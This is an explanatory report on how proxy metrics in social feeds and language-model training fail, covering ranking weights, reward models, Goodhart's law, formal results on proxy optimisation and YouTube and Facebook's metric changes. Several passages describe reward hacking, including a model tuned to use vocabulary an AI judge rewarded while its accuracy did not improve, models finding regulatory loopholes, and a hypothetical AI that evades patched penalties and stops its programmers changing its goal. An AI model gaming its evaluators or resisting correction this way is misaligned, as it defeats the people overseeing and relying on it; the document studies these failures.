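# Replacing Flawed Metrics in Optimised Systems, and Training Against Broad Harms to Society Instead

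## What is a proxy objective, and what does it mean to patch one?

A proxy objective, or proxy, is a measurable quantity that designers have a computer system maximise because they cannot measure what they want from it. The true objective is what the designers or the public actually want. A video site may want to show people videos they will be glad to have watched, but nobody can write that as a formula, so the engineers have the software maximise clicks or minutes of viewing. A company that builds a chatbot may want honest and useful answers, but its training software maximises a score that a second program gives each answer. When a system is found to have raised its proxy in ways that do not serve the true objective, its makers usually patch the proxy, which means changing it by picking another metric, subtracting points for the bad behaviour, or forbidding that behaviour.

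People have watched this happen most closely in social media feeds and language models, both of which are based on fairly simple arithmetic.

### How a feed ranks posts

*How does News Feed predict what you want to see?* (2021), by the Facebook managers Lada, Wang and Yan, describes how the company's feed worked in stages that year. The system first gathered every post that a person's friends, groups and pages had shared since the person last logged in, usually more than a thousand. It checked these against the company's integrity rules, and a light model then cut the pool to about 500. For each remaining post, larger models predicted how likely the person was to like it, comment on it and so on, and the system combined these predictions into one score. A last pass added variety, so that the feed did not show one video after another.

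The combining step is where the proxy sits. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + …

Each probability is the predicted chance that this viewer will take a particular action, and each weight is a number that the company chooses. *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) describes such a weighted average as the core ranking model of most social platforms. X, formerly Twitter, publishes its weights. Social Media Today reported that in August 2026 a like counted 0.5, a repost about 1, a reply about 5 and a copied link about 20, while a tap on "not interested" counted −43 and a report to the moderators −234.

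Those figures invite a misreading, that one report wipes out 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of X's code, corrects it: the weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer and have nothing to do with how many likes or reports a post has already collected. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large before a small predicted chance can move the score at all. Suppose the system is choosing between a friend's photo of a dog and a provocative political post, with these invented probabilities:

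| Predicted action | Weight | Dog photo | Political post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% → 0.100 | 4% → 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% → 0.050 | 8% → 0.400 |
| "Not interested" | −43 | 0.1% → −0.043 | 0.4% → −0.172 |
| Score | | 0.107 | 0.248 |

The political post ranks first even though the viewer is five times less likely to like it and four times more likely to dismiss it, because replies count enough to outweigh both.

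Likes, replies, clicks and viewing time are all forms of engagement, which *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) defines as the actions users take on the items a system recommends. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that engagement is practical because it gives the system feedback on every post it shows, whereas the effect of one ranking decision on whether someone still uses the site next year is almost impossible to measure. Engagement also suits companies that rely on advertising. This complicates the phrase "true objective", because a firm and its users may want different things, and a proxy can be good for the firm's revenue but bad for its users.

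It is fairly well documented that optimising for engagement often serves users poorly, since people reply to posts that annoy them and the formula counts those replies. Moehring and colleagues quote a 2018 note in which Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what the site allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". More recently, Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the algorithm was more likely to boost posts at odds with a user's values than posts in line with them.

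Moehring and colleagues point out, though, that a long comment, a purchase or a survey answer gives a platform much stronger evidence of what someone wants than a click or an idle scroll does.

### How a reward model steers a language model

A language model starts out by learning to continue text. To turn it into an assistant, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out in a survey of the field. People look at two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. From many such pairs the developers train a reward model, a second program that gives any answer a number. They fit those numbers so that differences between them predict the human choices, by a rule known as the Bradley–Terry model:

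chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, people should prefer A 50% of the time. If A leads by one point, they should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%.

The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score as highly as possible. Left unchecked, this would push it towards strange text that happens to score well, so they subtract a charge for drifting:

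maximise: average score − β × (distance from the original model)

The distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the new and original models give to the same answers, and β sets how heavily the new model is penalised for moving away from the original. The penalty makes sense because the reward model learned from a limited range of answers, and its scores are unreliable for kinds of answers that its training data hardly covered.

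Some developers replace the human judges with another AI model. For mathematics and programming, many use automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Wang and colleagues treat both as proxies too. A check on the final answer gives the same mark to sound reasoning and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

### When the proxy and the true objective part

Wang and colleagues write the difference between the true value of an answer and its proxy score as a "proxy gap". The gap does little harm while nothing pushes on it. Proxy gaming begins when a system, or the people who supply it with content, score well by ways that do not serve the true objective; where developers train the system by reward, the usual name is reward hacking. Over-optimisation is a later and worse stage, at which further gains on the proxy actually lower the true objective. A chatbot can pick up a few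 undeserved points for a confident tone while its answers are still, on the whole, getting better. That is gaming without over-optimisation. (Some researchers keep the term "reward hacking" for cases where the true objective falls.)

Imagine a video feed that ranks by predicted clicks. Its makers find that lurid thumbnails get the most clicks, so they switch to watch time, as YouTube did around 2012. Later they notice that people watch for hours and regret it, so they switch again, to ratings from a survey that asks whether a video was worth the viewer's time. The survey is closer to what the makers want. But they can't survey everyone after every video, so the software has to rank by *predicted* ratings, which are still a proxy for whether the video was worth watching.

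The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". In the popular version, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, argue that the name covers at least four mechanisms.

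In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for good luck. The video with the best click rate out of ten thousand, for instance, probably ranks first partly because of merit and partly because it appeared on a quiet afternoon. If merit and noise both follow a bell curve with the same spread, a video that scores four points above average has an expected merit only two points above average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric. It is also the mildest of the four variants, since under these assumptions the higher-scoring video still has the higher expected merit.

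In the extremal variant, the relationship between proxy and goal can reverse, because designers usually learn it from ordinary cases and hard optimisation leads away from them. Among typical videos, longer viewing may well go with more enjoyment, but the few with the longest viewing times are the ones that keep people up until three in the morning against their own wishes. The penalty for drift in language-model training guards against this variant.

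Causal Goodhart occurs when the designers' own intervention breaks the correlation between the proxy and the goal. For example, a company may correctly observe that satisfied users watch for longer, then turn on autoplay, which lengthens viewing without making anyone more satisfied.

The adversarial variant requires other people with their own aims, such as a creator who learns that watch time decides the ranking and stretches a three-minute answer to fifteen. It appears quickly. About a week after X published the August weights, Social Media Today was telling brands to optimise for re-sharing to reach more people.

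The four often occur together, and a designer looking at a bad feed may find it hard to tell which one is causing the problem. The right repair depends on the cause, since removing noise from a metric does nothing about creators who are studying it.

### Three kinds of patch

The most thorough patch replaces the metric, as when the video feed switches from clicks to watch time. The whole system then has a different target, and the designers have to relearn for the new metric all the relationships they had learned about the old one.

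A second kind of patch keeps the metric and adds a term to the formula or changes an existing term's weight. X does this continually. According to Mick's reading of its public code in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by early December 2026 X had changed the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in four steps, and had raised the weight on a like to 0.708. X also reduces the score of each further post by the same author, so the second keeps 62.5% of its points and the third 43.75%.

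With the December weights, and replies left at 5, the dog photo in the earlier example scores 0.136 and the political post 0.205. The gap is narrower, but the political post still ranks higher. In general, enough predicted replies can outweigh a penalty. Mick also describes a sharper correction, a label for posts that fish for replies, which removes the reply points from their score. (Mick could not confirm from the public code that the final switch was on.) With that label, the political post would drop to about −0.19, well below the dog photo. The correction depends on the labelling software recognising such posts, and the people who write them have good reason to disguise them.

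The third kind of patch is a ban. X applies visibility rules separately from its ranking, and these can let a post through, put it behind a warning, or drop it however high its score. For a language model, the equivalent might be a filter that blocks a certain type of answer. A ban reliably stops the behaviour it describes but has no effect on similar behaviour, which is a serious weakness if the underlying score still rewards that similar behaviour.

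### From individual measures to harms to society

Clicks, minutes and survey answers are all individual measures, meaning quantities that the company records for one user or one interaction, and the patches so far have all kept to such measures. Some of the damage that people attribute to feeds, such as lost sleep or money lost to a scam, would show up in individual measures if anyone looked. Other damage is society-level harm, meaning harm to relations between groups, to institutions or to the knowledge that a public shares. Examples are polarisation and extremism, which Moehring and colleagues list among the civic harms that critics connect with recommender systems. The example used most often in this report is social fragmentation, the loss of shared information, trust and contact between groups.

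Improving an individual measure can leave such a harm unchanged, or possibly make it worse. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based algorithm chose for them. Ranking tweets by users' stated preferences instead reduced angry and hostile content, but possibly reinforced echo chambers, in which people mostly meet opinions like their own. In the running case, the survey-ranked feed works as intended and makes each viewer happier with what they see, but two neighbours may have less and less in common to talk about.

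One response is to include the broad harm in what the system optimises. Researchers call a scoring rule that does this a societal objective function. It turns a social-science concept, such as hostility between political camps, into a number that a system can raise or lower. Designers can use the number as the whole objective, add it to an existing objective as another weighted term, or use it as a constraint, meaning a limit that the system must stay within while it maximises something else. For example, a system could maximise survey ratings provided that users' dislike of the opposing party does not rise by more than one degree on a hundred-degree scale.

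If a weighted term penalises hostility, enough extra satisfaction can always offset a little more of it. A constraint rules out that trade once hostility reaches the limit, but it gives the system no reason to reduce hostility below the limit, and somebody has to choose that limit. A ban is a crude constraint that software can check post by post. A limit on fragmentation is much harder to enforce because no single post breaks it. The harm builds up across millions of feeds, perhaps over years, and any measure of it would also be incomplete.

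The advantage of patching is that each correction fixes an observed failure using data the company already collects. The drawback is that it comes after the failure and fixes only that one. An objective or constraint that refers to the broad harm might also catch failures nobody thought to list, if anyone can build one that measures the right thing and keeps measuring it under optimisation pressure. Is it better to keep correcting the proxy or to target the harm directly?

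## Why does a replacement metric tend to fail in a new way?

Like the original, a replacement metric usually fails because it measures only some of the things people value. A system that optimises it hard takes time, space and attention away from everything else. The failure looks new because the new metric leaves out different things.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) puts this argument into a small mathematical model. Working through the model by hand makes it easier to see which assumptions the argument depends on.

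### A model of what a proxy leaves out

The model represents the state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. The true objective, U, increases with each of them. Resources are limited and every attribute uses some of them, so beyond a certain point the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a lower bound, the worst value it can take.

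The designers cannot write down U, so they choose a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and leaves the rest unmentioned. The system then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the system's resources allow.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). U is A + B + C + D. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, a resource limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. Because of the squaring, each further point in an attribute uses more of the limit than the last. Raising an attribute from 1 to 2 uses 3 units, while raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers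 have the system maximise A + B.

Their first theorem is that if the process settles, it settles at a state where every attribute the proxy omits is at its lower bound. Suppose the feed settled while community well-being was still above its minimum. The system could then lower well-being a little without changing the proxy. This would free some attention and screen space, which the system could use to raise revenue and therefore the proxy. So the proxy was not yet at its highest, and the feed had not settled. The same reasoning applies to every attribute the proxy omits, whatever method of optimisation the system uses.

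Many real proxies, such as clicks, are not things people value. The philosopher Neth notes in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem still applies to them, because its proof requires the proxy to rise with whatever it measures but does not require people to care about those things.

### Switching metrics in the four-attribute feed

The figures here are illustrative and do not come from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. The example sets a lower bound of 0 for each attribute and starts with little revenue but plenty of diversity and well-being, roughly like a chronological feed that nobody has yet tuned for profit. The table shows one smooth path the system could take as it maximises A + B.

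| A (revenue) | B (engagement quality) | C (diversity) | D (well-being) | Proxy, A + B | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.74 | 3.74 | 6 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.74 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At the start the squares add up to only 80, so the system can raise revenue and engagement quality without taking anything away. After that it has to trade, and the early trades are good ones. U reaches 20, the highest value this limit allows. From there the proxy keeps climbing while U falls, which is over-optimisation, and the end is by far the worst part. Between the last two rows the proxy gains 1%, and to get it the system gives up everything that remains of diversity and well-being. (A system could take some other path and miss the peak, but it would finish in the same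 place.)

Suppose the designers notice the damage and replace the metric with C + D. The system can now go back along the same path. U rises 41%, from 14.14 to 20, and anyone judging the new metric at that point would rightly call it a success. But if the optimisation continues, the feed ends with 7.07 each for diversity and well-being and nothing for revenue or engagement quality, and U falls back to 14.14. A trial that ended when U reached 20 would not detect this fall.

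The designers might instead keep A + B and add diversity as a third term. The feed then settles at 5.77 for each of the three attributes, which gives a U of 17.32. This patch does better than the switch because its gain over 14.14 lasts. But community well-being stays at zero, since raising it still wouldn't increase the proxy. With this resource limit, a proxy that adds up one, two, three or all four of the attributes ends with U at 10, 14.14, 17.32 or 20, respectively. Broader proxies lose less, and all the remaining loss falls on the attributes they omit.

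*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives two practical reasons why people can rarely put everything that matters into a proxy. A proxy that decides an ongoing competition has to be ready in time, so it cannot include long-term results. The editors of a scientific journal would like to know whether a study will hold up when others repeat it, but they have to accept or reject the paper years before anyone finds out. Measurement also costs money, so a test has a limited number of questions and a paper has a limited number of reviewers. Both problems apply to community well-being, which may take years to change and cannot be measured by a single click.

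### How far can the true objective fall?

The lower bound of zero limits the damage in the feed example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers cases where an unmentioned attribute can fall much further.

The theorem uses a condition called compactness, which requires that, for every level of U, the states that are at least that good and that the resource limit allows form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than that level. The theorem is that this condition holds exactly when the following guarantee does. For any level of U, however terrible, any proxy that omits at least one attribute, and any attribute it omits, optimising the proxy will eventually push U down to that level or below if the omitted attribute's lower bound is low enough.

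A slightly extended version of one of Neth's examples shows how this can happen. U is the sum of two attributes, happiness and beauty, and the proxy measures only happiness. The resource limit is 2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20. If beauty cannot go below 0, the system stops with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at 0. If beauty can fall as low as −10, the system gives up ten points of beauty to gain about 0.07 points of happiness, because only happiness counts towards the proxy. U then drops from about 4.25 to about −5.7.

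Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical assumptions, compactness holds if the value people get from each extra unit of resource spent on an attribute keeps shrinking towards zero. Such diminishing returns seem a fair assumption for most things on a feed, since a tenth video on one subject adds less than the first.

Neth accepts the model but argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because the guarantee applies only if some lower bound is low enough, and it may not be. If happiness and beauty both start at 2, with a lower bound of 0, then optimising happiness alone raises U from 4 to 4.25. A poor feed with 3 for each of its four attributes has a U of 12, and maximising A + B would raise that to 14.14. Compactness is too strong because it excludes any true objective that has a worst possible value. Compressing U onto a scale from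 0 to 1, without changing the ranking of states, would make the condition fail, although the feed would decline exactly as before.

He proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, requires that in every best possible state, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its minimum. By the first theorem, a system that fully optimises the proxy drives every unmentioned attribute to its minimum, so it cannot end up in a best state. The feed example meets this condition because every attribute is 5 in its only best state.

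Minimal Balance does not determine whether the system ends up worse than it began. Actual Balance holds when some attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Under this condition, optimising the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. For example, suppose a feed starts with scores of 4 each for revenue and engagement quality and 5 each for diversity and well-being, so U is 18. With no well-being, U is at most 17.32, so optimising even the broad proxy A + B + C eventually leaves U below its starting value.

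Actual Balance is sufficient for this kind of failure but not necessary. The feed in the table does not meet the condition, because it starts at 16, below 17.32, but maximising A + B still makes it worse.

These conditions also require less of anyone applying them. People can use Actual Balance without quantifying community well-being, as long as they agree that a feed with none of it would be worse than the present one, however much money it made. Neth gives the example of a university department that rewards its members for the number of papers they publish. Publishing more papers might make up for their being somewhat less significant, but no number of papers would make up for a total loss of significance.

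These results all concern the long run, as Neth admits, and don't show how soon the decline begins. A company could stop optimising or switch metrics in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under strong assumptions, designers can keep raising U if they keep changing the proxy or hold fixed the attributes it leaves out.

To stop in time, though, somebody has to know roughly where the peak is. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws on recent mathematical work to argue that nobody can know this in advance. If outstanding outcomes are more common than wild errors in the proxy, the highest scores mostly go to good outcomes and optimisation remains useful. If wild errors are more common, they get most of the highest scores, and further optimisation becomes useless or harmful. Measuring the errors would require the true objective, which the designers could not write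 down. The paper also calls the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, but this is a judgement, since the proofs cover only particular families of probability distributions. The difficulty of locating the peak matters for any replacement metric, because what a company learned about where watch time stopped being useful may not carry over to survey ratings.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems, published by Skalse and colleagues in 2022, about whether a replacement metric can be safe at any level of optimisation. A proxy is unhackable if no change in the system's behaviour can raise it while lowering the true objective. If the system can vary its behaviour freely in small steps, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all behaviours exactly as the true objective does, and useless ones that rank all behaviours equally. If the system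 can only choose from a finite list of behaviours, then under a mild condition a useful unhackable proxy always exists. This suggests that restricting a system's options can sometimes make an unhackable proxy possible when refining the metric cannot. However, the second theorem gives designers no way to recognise such a proxy when they don't know how the true objective ranks the listed behaviours.

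### Is reward hacking an equilibrium?

Economists met the same problem in designing wages. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests did not cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking. In the paper's model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, so a bonus for one task encourages work on it but also draws attention away from the others.

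They concluded that an employer should sometimes offer no bonus at all. For example, a homeowner who hires a builder for a renovation can check whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure care over detail, and a careless job is worth nothing. The best contract is then a fixed fee, with no reward for speed. This result depends on their model's assumption that people will do some work without a bonus and are willing to divide it as the owner asks.

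Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI systems and acknowledge the debt openly. They aim for a stronger conclusion, that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium, meaning the expected result of training any system on an incomplete evaluation, and so not a bug that engineers could eventually remove. They derive it from five axioms, which they intend to be beyond dispute:

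1. The quality of an answer has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
3. The system's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
4. The system has a limited amount of effort to spend, such as computing time.
5. When a system can combine several tools, many pairs of tools add a further quality to get right, such as whether the output of one suits the other.

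The main result uses the first four. It also uses an assumption about behaviour, that the system divides its effort as if it gave each quality a certain weight:

weight of an evaluated quality = λ × (its weight in the reward) + (1 − λ) × (its true weight)

weight of an unevaluated quality = (1 − λ) × (its true weight)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the evaluation, rather than what the designers really want, drives the system's behaviour. Qualities that aren't evaluated lose part of their weight, and the evaluation adds none back. Wang and Huang prove that the system therefore puts less effort into these qualities than it ideally would, and that the total value of its work is lower than ideal.

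An invented example shows what a patch does in this model. A chatbot's answers have three equally important qualities: accuracy, clarity and candour about what the chatbot doesn't know. λ is 0.5, each evaluated quality has a reward weight equal to its true weight, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The developers first evaluate only accuracy, then notice that the answers are muddled and add a check for clarity.

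| | Effort on accuracy | Effort on clarity | Effort on candour | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate accuracy only | 67% | 17% | 17% | 1.63 |
| Evaluate accuracy and clarity | 44% | 44% | 11% | 1.67 |
| Ideal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.73 |

As the developers hoped, the patch greatly improves clarity and makes the answers better overall. But the system now puts a third less effort into candour, which the developers didn't change, because clarity competes more strongly for that effort. If the developers look for the next problem, they will probably find it in candour.

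Wang and Huang use the fifth axiom to argue that the problem worsens as systems gain tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty tools form 190, so the number of qualities to check can grow with the square of the number of tools. Unless developers expand their evaluation just as fast, the share of qualities it covers shrinks towards zero.

The axioms assume more than they appear to. The critical one is the second, which states that no evaluation is infinite. In the proof, this means that the evaluation gives some qualities no weight at all. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that reducing quality to a single score does not by itself prove that hacking must occur, because a single score can still rank every answer correctly. In the chatbot example, a judge who gave one overall mark that counted accuracy, clarity and candour equally would lead the system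 to the ideal division of effort.

Wang and Huang anticipate this kind of objection and reply that an overall mark covers only one dimension and leaves the others uncontrolled. This reply fails within their own model, because the true objective there is a single weighted total, so an overall mark with the same weights would remove the distortion entirely. Their proof requires an evaluator that misses at least one dimension. Most evaluators people build surely do, but this doesn't follow from their being finite.

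The model also assumes that effort spent on one quality never improves another. Yet careful reasoning may well make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so work on the evaluated quality would also improve the unevaluated one. Wang and Huang accept that this weakens their effect, but argue that some distortion remains as long as the overlap is imperfect. Holmstrom and Milgrom had already made the distinction between competing and complementary tasks central. A bonus for one task harms another if the two compete for a teacher's effort, but it can help both if doing one makes the other easier. Posts on a screen mostly compete, since each place in the feed can hold only one of them, so the pessimistic case seems more natural for feeds. For language models, whether improving one quality harms or helps another probably depends on the qualities involved.

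Finally, the proof compares the trained system with an ideal one, and a system can fall short of the ideal and still improve steadily. In the chatbot example, the patch raised the total even as candour fell. The result is therefore closer to Minimal Balance than to Actual Balance, because the system does not reach the best state but may still be better than it was before.

Sometimes a higher score brings no change in actual performance. Wahi describes a working system in which an AI judge checked the reasons that a language model gave for its findings. A change to the model's instructions raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly by getting the model to use vocabulary that the judge rewarded, but the model's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

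### Why do banned behaviours return in another form?

Bans fail in a slightly different way, because the underlying score usually still rewards behaviour similar to what the designers forbid. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia that dealt largely with AI safety. If the designers penalise the best-scoring plan, the next-best plan is often the one that most resembles it without triggering the penalty.

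The entry illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with the rubbish. Encouraged, its programmers give it more computing power, which lets it consider more options, including giving people heroin. The programmers spot the plan and subtract 100 points for it, so the AI plans to use cocaine instead. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it starts planning research into a new drug that is not on the list. They define a category covering any drug the AI forces on people, so it plans to have a separate machine administer the drug. When they rule out machines, it plans to pay humans to do it, and when they rule out all involuntary use, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin by choice.

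The programmers penalise that too, and the AI goes back to helping with the rubbish. Everything seems fine until it becomes even more capable and finds a way to alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates. By this point in the story, it can stop the programmers from changing its goal.

In the story, the AI searches for whatever scores best, it has a huge range of options, and nobody can define a good outcome. Arbital lists these as preconditions for the problem and gives cases where they don't hold. In noughts and crosses, a designer who bans the centre square can inspect the whole board and confirm that no other square is almost the centre. Chess is far too large to inspect like this, but a program can identify a win exactly, so its makers don't need an endless series of patches. A social media feed is more like the happiness case, since the number of possible posts is practically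 unlimited and nobody has an exact test for a good one.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment on the entry that he did not expect sensible people to build a system that maximises something and rules out bad solutions with improvised penalties, because such a design looked hopeless from the start. He may be right about the advanced systems Yudkowsky had in mind, but many ordinary systems, including X's feed, have more or less this form.

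In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame. One winning idea was to use warships as fuel tenders, the supply ships that wait behind the lines, so that they could instantly swap places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers changed the rules to slow the swap down. By Lenat's account, the new rules opened more loopholes than they closed. In one, a fleet sank its own damaged ships so that they would not slow it down.

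Liu, Mou and colleagues tested the pattern on a much larger scale in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026). They built 72 simulated settings with written rules, in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Thirty-two of the settings reconstructed real regulations as they stood before officials closed a known loophole. A language model proposed strategies, a second model worked out the consequences and scored them, and the training rewarded high scores. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it, and any later strategy that broke the rule received no reward.

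The trained model rediscovered about 61% of the loopholes that officials had later closed, without being asked to look for them. Without the training, the same model with the same growing list of rules found about 43%. New rules kept pushing the search towards subtler loopholes, and rules written by a language model often blocked one version of a trick while leaving the mechanism behind it intact.

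The experiment somewhat favours this outcome. Liu and colleagues gave extra reward to any strategy that obeyed all the current rules and still beat the previous best score, which comes close to rewarding the nearest unblocked strategy. Their results are good evidence that such strategies are plentiful and that a trained model can find them, but weaker evidence of how often a model would do so in ordinary training, where it may have easier ways to score well.

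Arbital suggests that designers permit only behaviours they have approved, rather than everything except a list of bad ones. This is safer, but it gives up much of what makes a flexible system useful, and it would be hard to apply to a feed that receives millions of new posts a day.

Stuart Armstrong proposed a less drastic answer, which is to have the system learn what its patches have in common. He imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and then a red one after they forbid blue. A person who saw these rules would quickly conclude that the owners do not want broken vases. If the robot could also infer this general rule from the patches, the owners would not have to list every colour. Armstrong pointed out that even the first rule requires some learning of this kind, because the robot has to recognise a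 white vase in any room and any light.

He offered this as an open question, and one of his worries was that the system might learn to manipulate the people who write the patches. Yudkowsky's entry contains a more general reason for doubt. "Poisonous" is a simple word to a human being, but it covers an extremely irregular set of molecules, and a few dozen labelled examples would not be enough to show where that set begins and ends. If "harmful" is more like "poisonous" than like "broken vase", a system that learns from patches will still get many cases wrong, and optimising hard for high scores will tend to find those cases. Reward models already use part of Armstrong's idea, since they generalise from answers people have judged to new ones.

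## What happened when platforms replaced their metrics?

YouTube and Facebook have each replaced the main metric behind their recommendations, and there are fairly detailed records of what followed. YouTube explained its changes publicly. Facebook also announced its biggest change, but most of what outsiders know about the results comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave to regulators and the press in 2021.

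### YouTube, from views to watch time to surveys

Until 2012, YouTube's software recommended videos that attracted clicks, but people click before they have seen any of the video. In a 2021 account of its recommendation system, YouTube gave the example of a tennis fan who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match, clicks on a promising thumbnail and gets somebody in a bedroom talking about the match. The fan tries another video and gets the same thing, and the system counted both clicks as successes.

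In 2012 the company switched to watch time, first for suggested videos and later for search. It wanted the software to favour videos that lengthened the whole visit, including whatever the viewer watched next. Views immediately fell by 20%. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, cites the switch as a case where clicks fell at first but more people kept using the site in the long run.

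We can be fairly confident that the switch made people click less and watch more, since YouTube tested the search version in experiments. The effect on total viewing is less clear. YouTube announced that it had risen immediately, but Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that total time on the site had dropped along with views, even though the average time per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. Both could be right if time on the site included the minutes people used to spend looking for something to watch. YouTube inferred that viewers were happier from the extra watching, which amounts to using the new proxy to evaluate itself.

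Within months, some creators shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others padded theirs to collect more minutes of viewing. YouTube told both groups that these tricks might backfire, because the software measured viewing across the whole visit.

Watch time also included time that viewers did not value, even when nobody was gaming the metric. The engineer who wrote the 2021 account admitted that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. So YouTube began asking a sample of viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five stars, which it calls "valued watchtime". A model predicts everyone else's ratings, and the engineers hold back some of the survey ratings to check its predictions.

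Predictions of survey answers can be weak. One platform at the workshop told Cunningham and colleagues that its models' predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with people's answers, so they explain roughly 4% of the variation. Workshop participants also found it hard to get any answer other than four or five on a five-point scale. YouTube dealt with this in a 2018 survey by offering mostly superlatives, up to "absolutely outstanding". A survey metric is therefore much noisier than a count of minutes.

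Viewers can also be very satisfied with a bad video, such as one claiming that the Earth is flat, which is YouTube's own example. YouTube therefore overrides the satisfaction score for news and science. Human evaluators judge a sample of videos, a model extends their judgements to the rest, and the software demotes videos classed as "borderline", meaning close to breaking the site's rules. After this began in 2019, Americans' watch time on borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to fell by 70%. The drop in watch time is good evidence that the penalty reduces what it targets, though it is a poor guide to whether anyone's beliefs changed.

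### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook replaced its metric in January 2018. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the software would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher. Facebook said the change was for people's well-being. Mark Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with others, and he warned that time on the site would fall.

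Facebook also had a business reason. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) cites internal documents showing that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared people would eventually leave. Fortune (2018) reported that Zuckerberg made a version of this case to investors, telling them, "When you care about something, you're willing to see ads to experience it."

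The new metric, meaningful social interactions (MSI), counted actions because the software could not observe meaning. A like earned one point. A reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30, with multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. According to an internal document that KEYT reported on, Facebook surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and learned that who they interacted with mattered more than the type of interaction.

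In an invented example that leaves out the multipliers, a family photo with 100 likes and two long comments earns 160 points. A provocative post with 10 likes, 20 angry emojis and 15 long comments earns 560. If the angry emojis counted for nothing, the provocative post would still earn 460, because 450 of its points come from comments.

Tests in August 2018 found that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Posts from close connections were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But the change had almost no measured effect on well-being, its declared aim. Cunningham and colleagues cite a Facebook survey of 100,000 people that found no difference between users of the new feed and a group the company had kept on the old one for six months. Another test found 0.5% more people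 reporting the highest level of satisfaction. Neither result is strong evidence against the change, because broad measures like these rarely move enough for an experiment to detect.

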